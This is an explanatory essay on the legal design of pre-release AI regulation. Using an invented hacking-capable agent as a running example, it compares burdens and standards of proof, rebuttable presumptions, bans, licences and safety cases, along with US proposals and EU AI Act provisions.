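# Rebuttable presumptions, prohibitions and safety cases in the regulation of high-risk AI

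## Regulating an AI system before release: the basic terms

Regulating an AI system before release means deciding whether it may be released to the public, and on what conditions, before anyone has used it widely enough to find out what it does. The evidence is therefore always incomplete. In an invented example, a developer wants to release Model M to the public. M is a general-purpose AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and it is very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let attackers break in. In tests, M found many flaws but never got all the way into a simulated company network, and it refused most requests that looked criminal. It has harmed no one so far, but no one outside the company has used it. The regulator has read the test results and still has doubts, because the public will have years to work with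 M, compared with the testers' few weeks, and somebody may combine it with other software that makes it far more capable.

Both sides could be reasonable and still disagree. What happens to M then depends on the default rule (what happens if nobody proves anything) and on who has to prove what to change that outcome. Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 would treat M in opposite ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given members of Congress a draft bill for the largest AI developers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control,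 and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* (2026), that the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework takes the opposite approach. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities and receive federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Given the same test results and doubts, M would be on sale under Anthropic's draft but unreleased under Jayapal's framework. Neither is law. Anthropic's is an early private draft, and Jayapal has not introduced hers as a bill.

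### Acting before harm, and paying after it

Rules that apply before harm occurs include bans, licences and approvals. A ban keeps a system or practice off the market. A licence lets a particular firm carry on an activity under conditions, and an approval lets a particular product onto the market. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, that would apply earlier than release by requiring a permit from a new federal department for any work on "advanced" AI.

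Liability applies after harm has occurred. Suppose the developer releases M, and an attacker uses it to lock a hospital's records. If the hospital sues, it has to prove its loss and M's part in causing it. Under most liability rules, it also has to prove that the developer was careless or that M was defective. If it succeeds, the developer pays damages. The prospect of paying should make the developer careful in advance, but that care depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger, whereas an approval rule relies on the regulator's estimate.

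Each arrangement has a drawback. A court that hears the hospital's claim knows much more than the regulator did, because the attack has happened and investigators can sometimes trace it, but by then the hospital has already been harmed. The developer may also not have enough money to compensate everyone if the attack hits a thousand hospitals instead of one. A regulator who acts early spares the hospitals this harm but may keep a harmless and useful product from everybody, including the people who would have used M to find and repair flaws.

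A legislature can impose a duty of care on AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and also give the government power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do both. At the federal level, the United States still relies largely on promises. The heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes its measures, such as internal and external safety audits, as largely voluntary. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that the mandatory proposals in Congress have not yet become law, while several states have moved ahead with binding duties of their own.

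### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A definition from Black's Law Dictionary, which the New York Courts quote in *What is burden of proof?*, extends this to questions where "the answer is simply too difficult to find", a description that fits M rather well.

American lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. The burden of persuasion falls on the side that must lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under a Department of Labor rule, workers claiming benefits won when the evidence was evenly balanced. An administrative judge found the evidence equally good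 on both sides as to whether one claimant, the coal miner Andrew Ondecko, had black lung disease and whether it had disabled him, so she awarded him benefits. The Supreme Court rejected the rule because the federal statute on administrative procedure puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for the order. Ondecko's award therefore could not stand, even though the medical evidence had not changed.

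Unless Congress writes the statute differently, the same logic would put the burden of persuasion on the developer when it applies for approval and on the agency when it seeks an order against M.

The duties of production and persuasion can fall on different parties. *Greenwich Collieries* concerned persuasion, but production may matter just as much for M, since the developer has the model, the logs and the test results, and the regulator starts with none of them. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an article on the economics of these rules, assumes a court that cannot search for information itself and must rely on what the parties present. A regulator without its own testing staff is in a similar position. A statute could therefore require the developer to hand over its evidence and still require the regulator to prove that M is too dangerous.

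### How convincing the proof must be

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Three standards are common in American law. The usual standard in civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more likely than not to be true. Clear and convincing evidence is more demanding. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is the most demanding.

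The same evidence can fail to prove a claim beyond a reasonable doubt but still prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, as a firearms case from South Carolina shows. In March 1977 a jury acquitted Patrick Mulcahey of dealing in guns without a licence. Two weeks later the government brought a civil claim to keep the guns, and the two sides agreed to give the judge the transcript of the criminal trial in place of new testimony. In *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina counted seven purchases, three sales and seventeen offers to sell within eight months. It found by a preponderance of the evidence that Mulcahey had dealt in guns without a licence, and ordered forfeiture of all the guns except nine that belonged to his family. An appeals court reversed, but in 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government,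 reasoning that an acquittal proves only that there was a reasonable doubt about guilt.

The experiment is imperfect because Mulcahey had admitted trading without a licence and argued that government agents had entrapped him, so the jury may have acquitted him for some reason other than weak proof. The Supreme Court said that the jury's reason made no difference. The civil judge also had written answers from Mulcahey that the jury never saw. Still, the government needed less certainty to take the guns than to punish Mulcahey, and the Court treated the forfeiture as a way of keeping potentially dangerous weapons away from unlicensed dealers. Refusing to let M onto the market looks more like taking the guns, which is some reason to think a regulator need not be sure beyond reasonable doubt before refusing.

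"Safe" must also be defined before anyone can prove that M is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest, for example, a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the period for which the developer wants to run the system. That figure is an acceptable level of risk, and it is part of the claim that somebody has to prove. The standard of proof is separate and concerns how sure the regulator must be that the claim is true. A regulator could set a very strict limit on risk and then accept weak evidence that M meets it.

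A numerical example shows how burden and standard interact. Suppose the regulator, after weighing everything, is 40% confident that M is too dangerous to release, and so 60% confident that it is safe enough. The standard could be "more than 50% confident" or "more than 75% confident". Courts do not use such exact figures, and 75% just represents a demanding standard.

| Who bears the burden | Standard: over 50% | Standard: over 75% |
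|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show that M is too dangerous | Released (40% falls short) | Released (40% falls short) |
| Developer must show that M is safe enough | Released (60% suffices) | Refused (60% falls short) |

In general, if the standard is *s* (at least 50%), who bears the burden changes the outcome whenever the regulator's confidence in the danger is between 1 − *s* and *s*. At a 75% standard, that means between 25% and 75%. At 50%, the burden matters only in an exact tie, which was Ondecko's situation. So once both sides have presented their evidence, moving the burden to the developer changes fewer outcomes than supporters may hope if the standard is only "more likely than not", but it changes a great many if the standard is demanding.

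The calculation assumes the evidence is the same whoever has the burden of proof, but a developer that has to prove safety will presumably run more tests than one that can wait for the regulator to prove danger.

### Two meanings of "high-risk AI"

People use "high-risk AI" to mean two different things. The first meaning comes from the European Union's AI Act, which lists uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores credit, grades exams or helps the police with forensic analysis. Providers may sell such systems, but they must first put controls in place and reduce the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards, to an acceptable level. A system's purpose matters more than its sophistication, so even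 a fairly crude program that rejects job applicants can qualify.

The second meaning of "high-risk" covers highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm, whatever their buyers intend to do with them. Most are frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Legal terms for this group include "frontier models", as defined in California law, and "general-purpose models with systemic risk", under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles such risks, covers both categories. M is high-risk in this second sense. If an employer used M to sort job applications, that use would also be high-risk in the first sense.

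The same legal forms can serve both meanings, because a ban or an approval rule doesn't depend on the kind of harm. Either rule must specify which systems it covers, what the default is, and who bears the burden of proof. Hiring software is covered because of its use, while M might be covered because of the computing power used to train it or its score on a test of hacking skill.

The maker of a hiring program can run it on ten thousand old applications and compare the rejection rates of men and women. It is harder to decide how large a difference the law should tolerate, and Teichmann points out that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms of this kind. With M, hardly anyone would defend a mass cyberattack as an acceptable outcome, and the hard part is measuring its likelihood, which nobody can do from past cases. Baker Botts observes that, according to incident reports published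 by leading laboratories, no AI incident has yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it covers earlier models that were less capable than M.

Evidence about M is therefore indirect. Testers choose tasks that stand in for a real attack and see whether M can do them. If M fails, the developer can offer an inability argument: M is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even when somebody tries to make it. Clymer and colleagues point out that this argument works only if the testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model, and that testers will probably not discover the best ways of combining it with other software. The regulator has the same doubt about M. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder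 as models become more powerful.

### The safety case, and how the questions connect

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, and an evaluator such as a regulator judges whether it holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

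The choice of rule for M, the reason for restricting it before it has hurt anyone, and the test for rebuttal all depend on one another. If the law presumes M too dangerous to release but lets the developer rebut that presumption, the developer needs to know what would count as a rebuttal. If no evidence could ever satisfy the regulator, the presumption is in effect a ban, and if any document will satisfy it, the presumption is only a filing requirement. The right test also depends on why the law restricts M early. If the reason is that the harm would be enormous and irreversible, a few encouraging test results should not be enough to lift the restriction, and it may be better to prohibit M whatever its developer can show. If the reason is only that regulators know too little about M, better evidence should be able to lift the restriction.

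## Categorical prohibitions, rebuttable presumptions and licences

A categorical prohibition would keep M off the market whatever evidence of safety its developer offered. Under a rebuttable presumption, M would also start out unreleased, but the developer would have a way to get it released. Broun (1984), in *The Unfulfillable Promise of One Rule for All Presumptions*, describes a true presumption as a rule of law under which, once one set of facts is proved, the court must accept another fact unless the other side brings evidence against it. In his North Carolina example, proof that a deed is in the public register counts as proof that the owner signed it and handed it over, and anyone who denies the handover has to bring evidence.

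Registration is easy to check, but a handover forty years ago is not. Similarly, a regulator can look up M's test score but can't check whether M will one day help somebody shut down a hospital.

### The seven settings

A legislature that wants a presumption for models like M has seven choices to make. The table fills them in with invented values.

| Setting | Choice for Model M |
|---|---|
| Trigger fact | The model finds more than half of the flaws planted in a standard set of programs |
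| Presumed fact | The model is too dangerous to release to the public |
| Who may rebut | Only the developer |
| Admissible evidence | Test results and logs, including outside testers' reports, but nothing about the model's benefits |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence, represented again as more than 75% confidence |
| Who decides | The regulator, with an appeal to a court |
| What is allowed meanwhile | Use inside the company, and testing by security firms that the regulator has vetted |

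Suppose M found 70% of the planted flaws, so the presumption applies. The regulator is still 60% confident that M is safe enough. That is below the 75% threshold, so M is not released.

If the trigger fact were the computing power used in training rather than a test score, the regulator could identify M before anyone had tested it, and the developer could not avoid the presumption by training M to do badly on the test. But the presumption would also cover a huge model that only translates novels, and it would miss a small model built for break-ins.

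American courts have worried about this kind of loose fit. The committee notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301* describe two railway cases. In 1910 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that treated an injury from a running train as initial evidence of the railway's negligence. The Court reasoned that a law may create such an inference if the proven fact is rationally connected to the presumed one and the railway can still present its own evidence. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia law that made the railway prove it had taken care, because a collision at a crossing was not by itself evidence of anyone's negligence. The committee conceded that the two decisions leave the reader "in a state of some confusion". A trigger based on a test of hacking skill would probably be upheld under either decision, since such skill is obviously connected to the danger, but a trigger based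 on the developer's number of employees might not be.

The presumed fact could be narrower, for example that M can break into a company network unaided. The developer's best evidence, that M never got all the way into the simulated network, would then bear directly on the presumed fact. M's refusals of criminal requests would no longer be relevant, since a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. The developer might well rebut the presumption without having to address the regulator's concern that somebody could combine M with other software.

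Who may rebut the presumption matters when the developer loses interest in doing so. If the developer goes bankrupt, or prefers to sell M to one large customer, a group of hospitals that wants M for checking its own software cannot rebut the presumption under the rule in the table. A rule that let any affected person bring evidence would allow the hospitals to try, but they would still need access to M to test it.

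A regulator could weigh M's benefits against its harms, as medicines regulators do. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI regulated in roughly this way, as he explained in a debate that Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. To allow this, the legislature would have to widen the rule on admissible evidence so that the developer could show how many flaws M would help defenders repair. It would also have to change the presumed fact in the table to something like "M would do more harm than good". Evidence of benefits cannot rebut the current presumed fact, because a useful model may still be too dangerous.

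Lowering the standard of proof to "more than 50%" allows M to be released. Changing who decides has a less predictable effect. A regulator with its own testers might notice that the company's testers gave M too little time, whereas a judge would depend on one side's expert to point it out. A legislature could refuse permission for reasons unrelated to the tests.

Whether M can be sold while the regulator decides may matter most to the people involved. The developer gains from every delay if M can stay on sale. If M has to stay off the market, delay costs the developer money, and a slow regulator could force it to abandon the product without ever ruling against it. The legislature might therefore set a deadline and allow M to go on sale automatically if the regulator hasn't decided within ninety days. That would return much of the burden to the regulator, even though the statute still presumed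 M dangerous.

### What rebuttal does: Thayer and Morgan

Evidence lawyers have long disagreed about what happens when the other side produces contrary evidence. The disagreement goes back to the nineteenth-century scholar James Thayer, whose name is attached to the "bursting bubble" theory. On this view a presumption only forces the other side to produce evidence. If somebody produces enough evidence for a jury to find that the owner never handed over the deed, the presumption vanishes. The jury may still reason that registered deeds have usually changed hands, but the person relying on the deed has to persuade them. (Broun notes that Thayer himself was less rigid than the doctrine named after him.)

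Edmund Morgan, a law professor who helped draft model evidence codes, thought that a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion itself. Whoever denied the handover would have to convince the jury that it never happened. Morgan argued that a reason good enough to make one side produce evidence is also good enough to decide the case when the jury is evenly split. American courts already treat some presumptions this way. Someone who claims that a child born during a marriage is illegitimate almost always has to prove it, and many courts demand clear and convincing evidence.

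The advisory committee's draft of Rule 301, which Congress considered in the 1970s, followed Morgan and rejected the bursting bubble as too "slight and evanescent". The House committee thought Morgan's version too strong and Thayer's too weak, so it proposed that a presumption should count as evidence, to be weighed with everything else. The Senate committee replied that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself, and noted that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 "troublesome years". The Senate's version became law. It requires the party facing a presumption to produce evidence to rebut it, but leaves the burden of persuasion with whoever had it originally.

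The treatise chapter *Federal Rule 301* reports that courts and commentators read the rule as essentially adopting Thayer's view. Broun found the rule less clear, because some scholars had argued that a judge could still tell the jury about the policy behind a presumption after contrary evidence came in.

Suppose the government has to ask a federal judge to halt M, as in Anthropic's draft, and Congress adds a presumption that any model above the test score is too dangerous. If Congress doesn't specify how the presumption can be rebutted, Rule 301 would presumably apply. Once the government proves M's score, the developer loses if it offers no evidence. If it files the testers' report, a reasonable person could conclude from the failed break-ins that M is safe enough, so the presumption disappears and the government has to persuade the judge that M is too dangerous. A judge who is only 40%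 confident of that will let the release go ahead.

On Morgan's view, the developer would have to persuade the judge that M is safe enough. The judge is 60% confident that it is, so the developer would still succeed at the ordinary civil standard. Someone who wants a strict AI law would therefore also need Congress to raise the standard of proof.

Thayer's version has some force in a field where the developer holds nearly all the evidence, because a developer that wants to sell M has to show some of it. But the developer may choose which evidence to show, so it could file three encouraging reports and withhold a worrying one. The amount required is also modest. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301* requires evidence "sufficient to permit reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist". Under the bursting-bubble theory, such evidence is enough even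 if the judge ultimately does not believe it. A legislature that chose Thayer's version would therefore want a separate duty to hand over every test result, good or bad.

Congress can give a particular presumption Morgan's effect by saying so in the statute, and there are precedents for choosing a stronger effect. The explanatory note to North Dakota's Rule 301 justifies a stronger effect by the "important social considerations" behind presumptions. California shifts the burden of persuasion only for presumptions that serve a public policy, not for those that merely help to settle a particular dispute.

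Broun doubts that any single rule can work. Of nineteen presumptions in a leading work on North Carolina evidence, he counts only three that clearly operate as Thayer's theory describes, and eight that assign the burden of persuasion. He also cites a shipping case in which a drifting vessel hit a moored one. The court set Rule 301 aside and made the party whose vessel had drifted prove that it was not negligent. A court could easily treat the developer of an escaped AI model the same way, but a developer would prefer to know beforehand. An AI statute that only presumes danger leaves the courts to decide how much the developer must do to rebut the presumption.

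### Neighbouring legal forms

An irrebuttable, or conclusive, presumption can't be overcome by contrary evidence. In North Carolina, Broun reports, workers' compensation law conclusively presumes that a dead employee's widow depended on him entirely. Even if she earned twice his salary, the employer can't use her payslips to argue otherwise. Broun sees this as a rule giving widows the status of dependants rather than a real presumption. Likewise, a conclusive presumption that every model above a certain score is too dangerous to release would be a ban on releasing those models. M's developer could dispute the trigger fact by arguing that the testers had miscounted the flaws, but it could not admit the score and show that M is safe anyway.

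An exception takes certain cases out of a rule. If the law forbids the release of agents like M except to hospitals, a sale to a hospital is lawful and nobody has to show that M is safe. Somebody may still have to show that the exception applies, and statutes do not always make clear who. A Massachusetts statute once made owners liable for injuries caused by their dogs unless the victim was trespassing or teasing the dog. Courts read it as requiring a plaintiff aged two and a quarter to prove that he had not been teasing the dog.

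With a waiver, the rule covers M, but an official agrees not to apply it. The official may believe that M is dangerous and still grant the waiver for a reason unrelated to its safety, such as a wave of attacks that M could help to stop.

An affirmative defence comes up only after somebody has brought a case. The defendant must then prove a further fact that excuses it, even if everything in the claim is true. The committee behind Rule 301 thought Georgia's railway law could have taken this form, making the railway liable for any injury by a train unless it proved that it had not been negligent. A similar law for AI would leave the developer free to release M on its own judgement. If an attacker then used M against a hospital, the developer would have to prove in court that it had taken proper precautions. It would bear the same burden of persuasion as under Morgan's view, but M would already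 have been on sale, perhaps for years.

A safe harbour protects a developer from a penalty or a lawsuit if it takes certain listed steps, such as paying for outside tests before release. A developer that skips those steps has not necessarily broken the law, but it has to defend itself in the ordinary way if somebody sues.

A licence is a permission, whereas a presumption is a way of deciding whether M is too dangerous. The regulator could use both, by accepting the developer's rebuttal and then issuing a licence on condition that the developer checks its customers' identities. It could withdraw the licence if the developer stopped checking. But many licences, such as fishing licences, involve no presumption of danger.

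If it is unclear whether a rule is a rebuttable presumption or a prohibition with discretionary waivers, one test is what happens when the developer meets the standard of proof. Under a rebuttable presumption, the regulator must then stop treating M as too dangerous, and the developer can appeal if it doesn't. Under a prohibition with discretionary waivers, an official may refuse a waiver however good the evidence is.

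### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon among supporters. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories want the prohibition to stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

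This is better described as a prohibition with minimum conditions for ending it than as a presumption of danger that evidence could rebut. Even if a developer convinced every scientist that its system was safe, the second condition would keep the ban in place if the public still didn't want the system. A developer also can't submit a scientific consensus to a regulator, because consensus depends on people the developer doesn't control. The wording makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so nobody would have to lift the ban even if both were met. It also leaves several of the seven settings unspecified, including who decides.

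That may be an unfair standard for a text of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, said that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained. But Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the gaps mattered, especially the trigger. In his debate with Tegmark, he imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but a statutory definition of superintelligence could easily cover it.

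Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. If plausible experts thought a system could cause harm, its developer would have to demonstrate to an agency that it met safety standards, for example that it would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons. Ball correctly called this a licensing regime. It differs from the rule in the statement because the developer can satisfy it by its own efforts, without public support. But experts disagree about which systems could cause serious harm, so a developer might not know whether Tegmark's rule covered its model until it found out which experts the agency listened to.

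### When "until proven safe" means never

The possibility of lifting a ban on superintelligence bothered Ball more than the ban itself. In an exchange quoted by the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said never to build it. The phrase "until proven safe" concerned him because he could not see how existing research would continue in practice.

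Taken literally, a demand for proof of safety is a full ban, because nobody can prove that M will never help an attacker, just as nobody can prove that an airliner will never crash. AI researchers do not agree on what a proof about M would look like. A legislature that passed such a demand would ban M without saying so, perhaps unintentionally, and the developer would keep spending money on tests that could not provide the required proof.

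The usual reply is that regulators don't ask for proof in that sense. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe either, and argues that the aim, as with most things, is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In Shapira's debate, Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power. He said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building, and can choose any design that meets this limit. Even Ball's own account of aviation partly supports the reply. He said the regulator asks for positive statements about parts of a plane, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash.

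The reply answers the literal objection, but it assumes that someone can write the standard. Ball doubted that anyone could for systems this general, and he expected a regulator with broad powers to start acting on other concerns, such as by refusing a model because it would eliminate jobs. The difficulty seems manageable for M. The regulator could announce that M may go on sale if outside experts, given three months and the best add-on software available, fail to get it through a simulated company network. The test might be too easy or too hard, but a developer would know what it had to do. The regulator is operating a ban if it can't name any result that would satisfy it, or if it names a new one each time M passes.

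It may be that nobody can meet a sensible safety standard for superintelligence today, though somebody could later. Requiring developers to meet it would then amount to a ban for now, and how long the ban lasts would depend partly on what the law allows in the meantime. Ball pointed out that researchers have to build at least large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe. If the law forbids that, the evidence needed to lift the ban may never exist. If it lets a few approved groups build the system, they have a monopoly on a very powerful technology, which Ball thought could also be dangerous. Tegmark, less troubled by the delay, would rather have superintelligence safely in twenty years than take the risk in three, and use controllable AI tools until then.

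A presumption can also be too easy to rebut. Suppose M's developer only has to file a form stating that it has tested M and considers it safe. Every developer will file the form, and the presumption will keep nothing off the market. A longer form may not help much. If the regulator demands six thousand pages but never checks the argument in them, large companies with compliance departments will get through and small ones won't, regardless of whose model is safer. Such a law amounts to a notification duty, which has some value because the regulator learns that M exists and the developer might be penalised for lying. Even Thayer's undemanding version would require more, because a signature alone gives a reasonable person little ground for concluding that M is safe enough.

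### A ban that only Congress may lift

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), published by the legal research group LawAI, proposes a default ban on certain uses of AI by the U.S. government. Congress would list these "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. O'Keefe worries about abuse of power, because an AI system could do the work of a whole department and obey unlawful orders, whereas soldiers and civil servants can refuse such orders and have reasons to fear the consequences of obeying them.

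If federal investigators wanted to use M to search suspects' computers, they could develop and test it without asking Congress, because O'Keefe's plan would authorise testing in advance. The plan would also authorise classes of AI unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow systems that do one kind of task. Before investigators could use M on real cases, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could then pass an ordinary law allowing that one deployment, and the ban would otherwise remain. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

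The president's proposal resembles a rebuttal and would contain much of the same evidence. But Congress could reject it however strong the evidence was. O'Keefe counts this as an advantage, because members could turn down a system for reasons that no one could have written into a statute beforehand, such as doubts about its "character". He compares the process to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. In legal form, then, the scheme is a categorical prohibition to which Congress may add exceptions one at a time. Each exception could closely resemble a licence, with reporting duties, an expiry date and a clause cancelling the approval if the agency ignored a safeguard.

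O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a gridlocked Congress would judge complicated technology poorly and might leave the government unable to use AI where it needs it. He responds by proposing a new office of technical experts working for Congress, and by arguing that an executive free to automate itself without closer oversight would be worse. The office could help members understand M, but it could not make them vote. M's developer can take a regulator to court for ignoring its evidence, whereas a president whose proposal never reaches a vote has no similar remedy. The ban then stays in force however well the system did in testing.

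## Presumptions and prohibitions in current AI law

Neither the EU AI Act nor any of the American state laws discussed here treats a model like M as too dangerous to release until its developer shows otherwise. The presumptions in these laws settle smaller matters, such as which duties a developer has or who wins a lawsuit, and some help the developer. The table sorts the main ones. In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.

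| Provision | Trigger fact | What the law presumes | Who can rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6 | The system has a listed use, such as hiring | It is high-risk | The provider, unless the system profiles people |
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Training took more than 10^25 operations | The model has high-impact capabilities | The provider, before the European Commission |
| AI Act, Article 40 | The provider followed an official European standard | The system or model meets the Act's requirements | The authorities |
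| Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | For example, the manufacturer withheld evidence | The product was defective | The manufacturer |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect | The developer made the required disclosures | It took reasonable care | The attorney general |

### The European bans

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids a short list of practices. For example, a company may not build a database of faces by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and an employer may not use AI to read its staff's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the bans covers M, because none concerns skill at hacking.

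The ban on live biometric identification has the most elaborate exceptions. The police use this technique to compare the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. They may do so only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Their country must already have a law allowing such searches. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a judge or an independent authority, who must find the search necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, they can start scanning first and ask for permission within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the results.

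All of this concerns the police's need for the search. An exception differs in practice from a rebuttal because it depends on that need rather than on evidence that the system is safe. Even if a vendor proved that its cameras never misidentify anyone, the police would still have no right to use them to catch shoplifters.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), an amending law passed in 2026, bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. An app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs is illegal however carefully its maker runs it. But selling a general image generator is illegal only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification,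 and the generator lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it.

So the ban always applies to the undressing app, but applies to the general generator only if it lacks safeguards. The wording makes missing safeguards part of the offence, which suggests that the authority has to show they were missing, even though the company has the filters and the logs. People will probably also argue about "reliably", since the regulation doesn't define it with a number. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts sounds reliable, but it would let through a thousand in every million.

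### Leaving the high-risk list

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk, even if its use is on the Act's high-risk list, provided the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

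A program that converts job applications into a common format would probably count as performing a narrow procedural task. A program that ranks the applicants would not, because ranking them involves profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate traits such as a person's performance or reliability. The Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk, so the presumption is conclusive even if the rankings are fair.

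The rebuttal is easy to make. Under Article 6(4), the provider writes down its assessment before selling the system, registers the system in the EU database, and gives the assessment to the authorities if they ask. It does not need anyone's approval first. If an authority suspects that the provider is wrong, it has to investigate and reach its own conclusion, and it can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. In practice, therefore, the authorities have to find the faulty assessments.

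The European Union did not change these two paragraphs in 2026, but it narrowed the other high-risk category, safety components of regulated products such as machines. Software used solely for convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The EU also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until the duties for listed uses apply, a provider avoids very little by leaving the high-risk list.

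### Rebutting the presumption for large models

Articles 51 and 52 are the closest European match for M. They concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

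Suppose M has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations

That is 24 times the threshold, and M would cross it about 4% of the way through training.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan training runs of this size long in advance, so the two weeks may well start before training does. Article 52(2) allows the developer to contest the classification by sending arguments with the notification. These must show that, because of its specific characteristics, M "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

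Before training M, the developer doesn't have its best evidence, because it can't yet report that M failed to get into the simulated company network. It could describe the training data and extrapolate from smaller models, which might be enough for a huge model trained only to translate novels. For M, though, an honest developer would have to predict that the model will be very good at finding software flaws.

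Even if the developer could use the finished test results, they would be of limited help. The failed break-ins suggest a limit to what M can do, but the Act requires a comparison with other advanced models, which may have the same limit. M's refusals of criminal requests are evidence of how it behaves, but little evidence of what it can do. The Commission would also want to know how many people will use M, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach.

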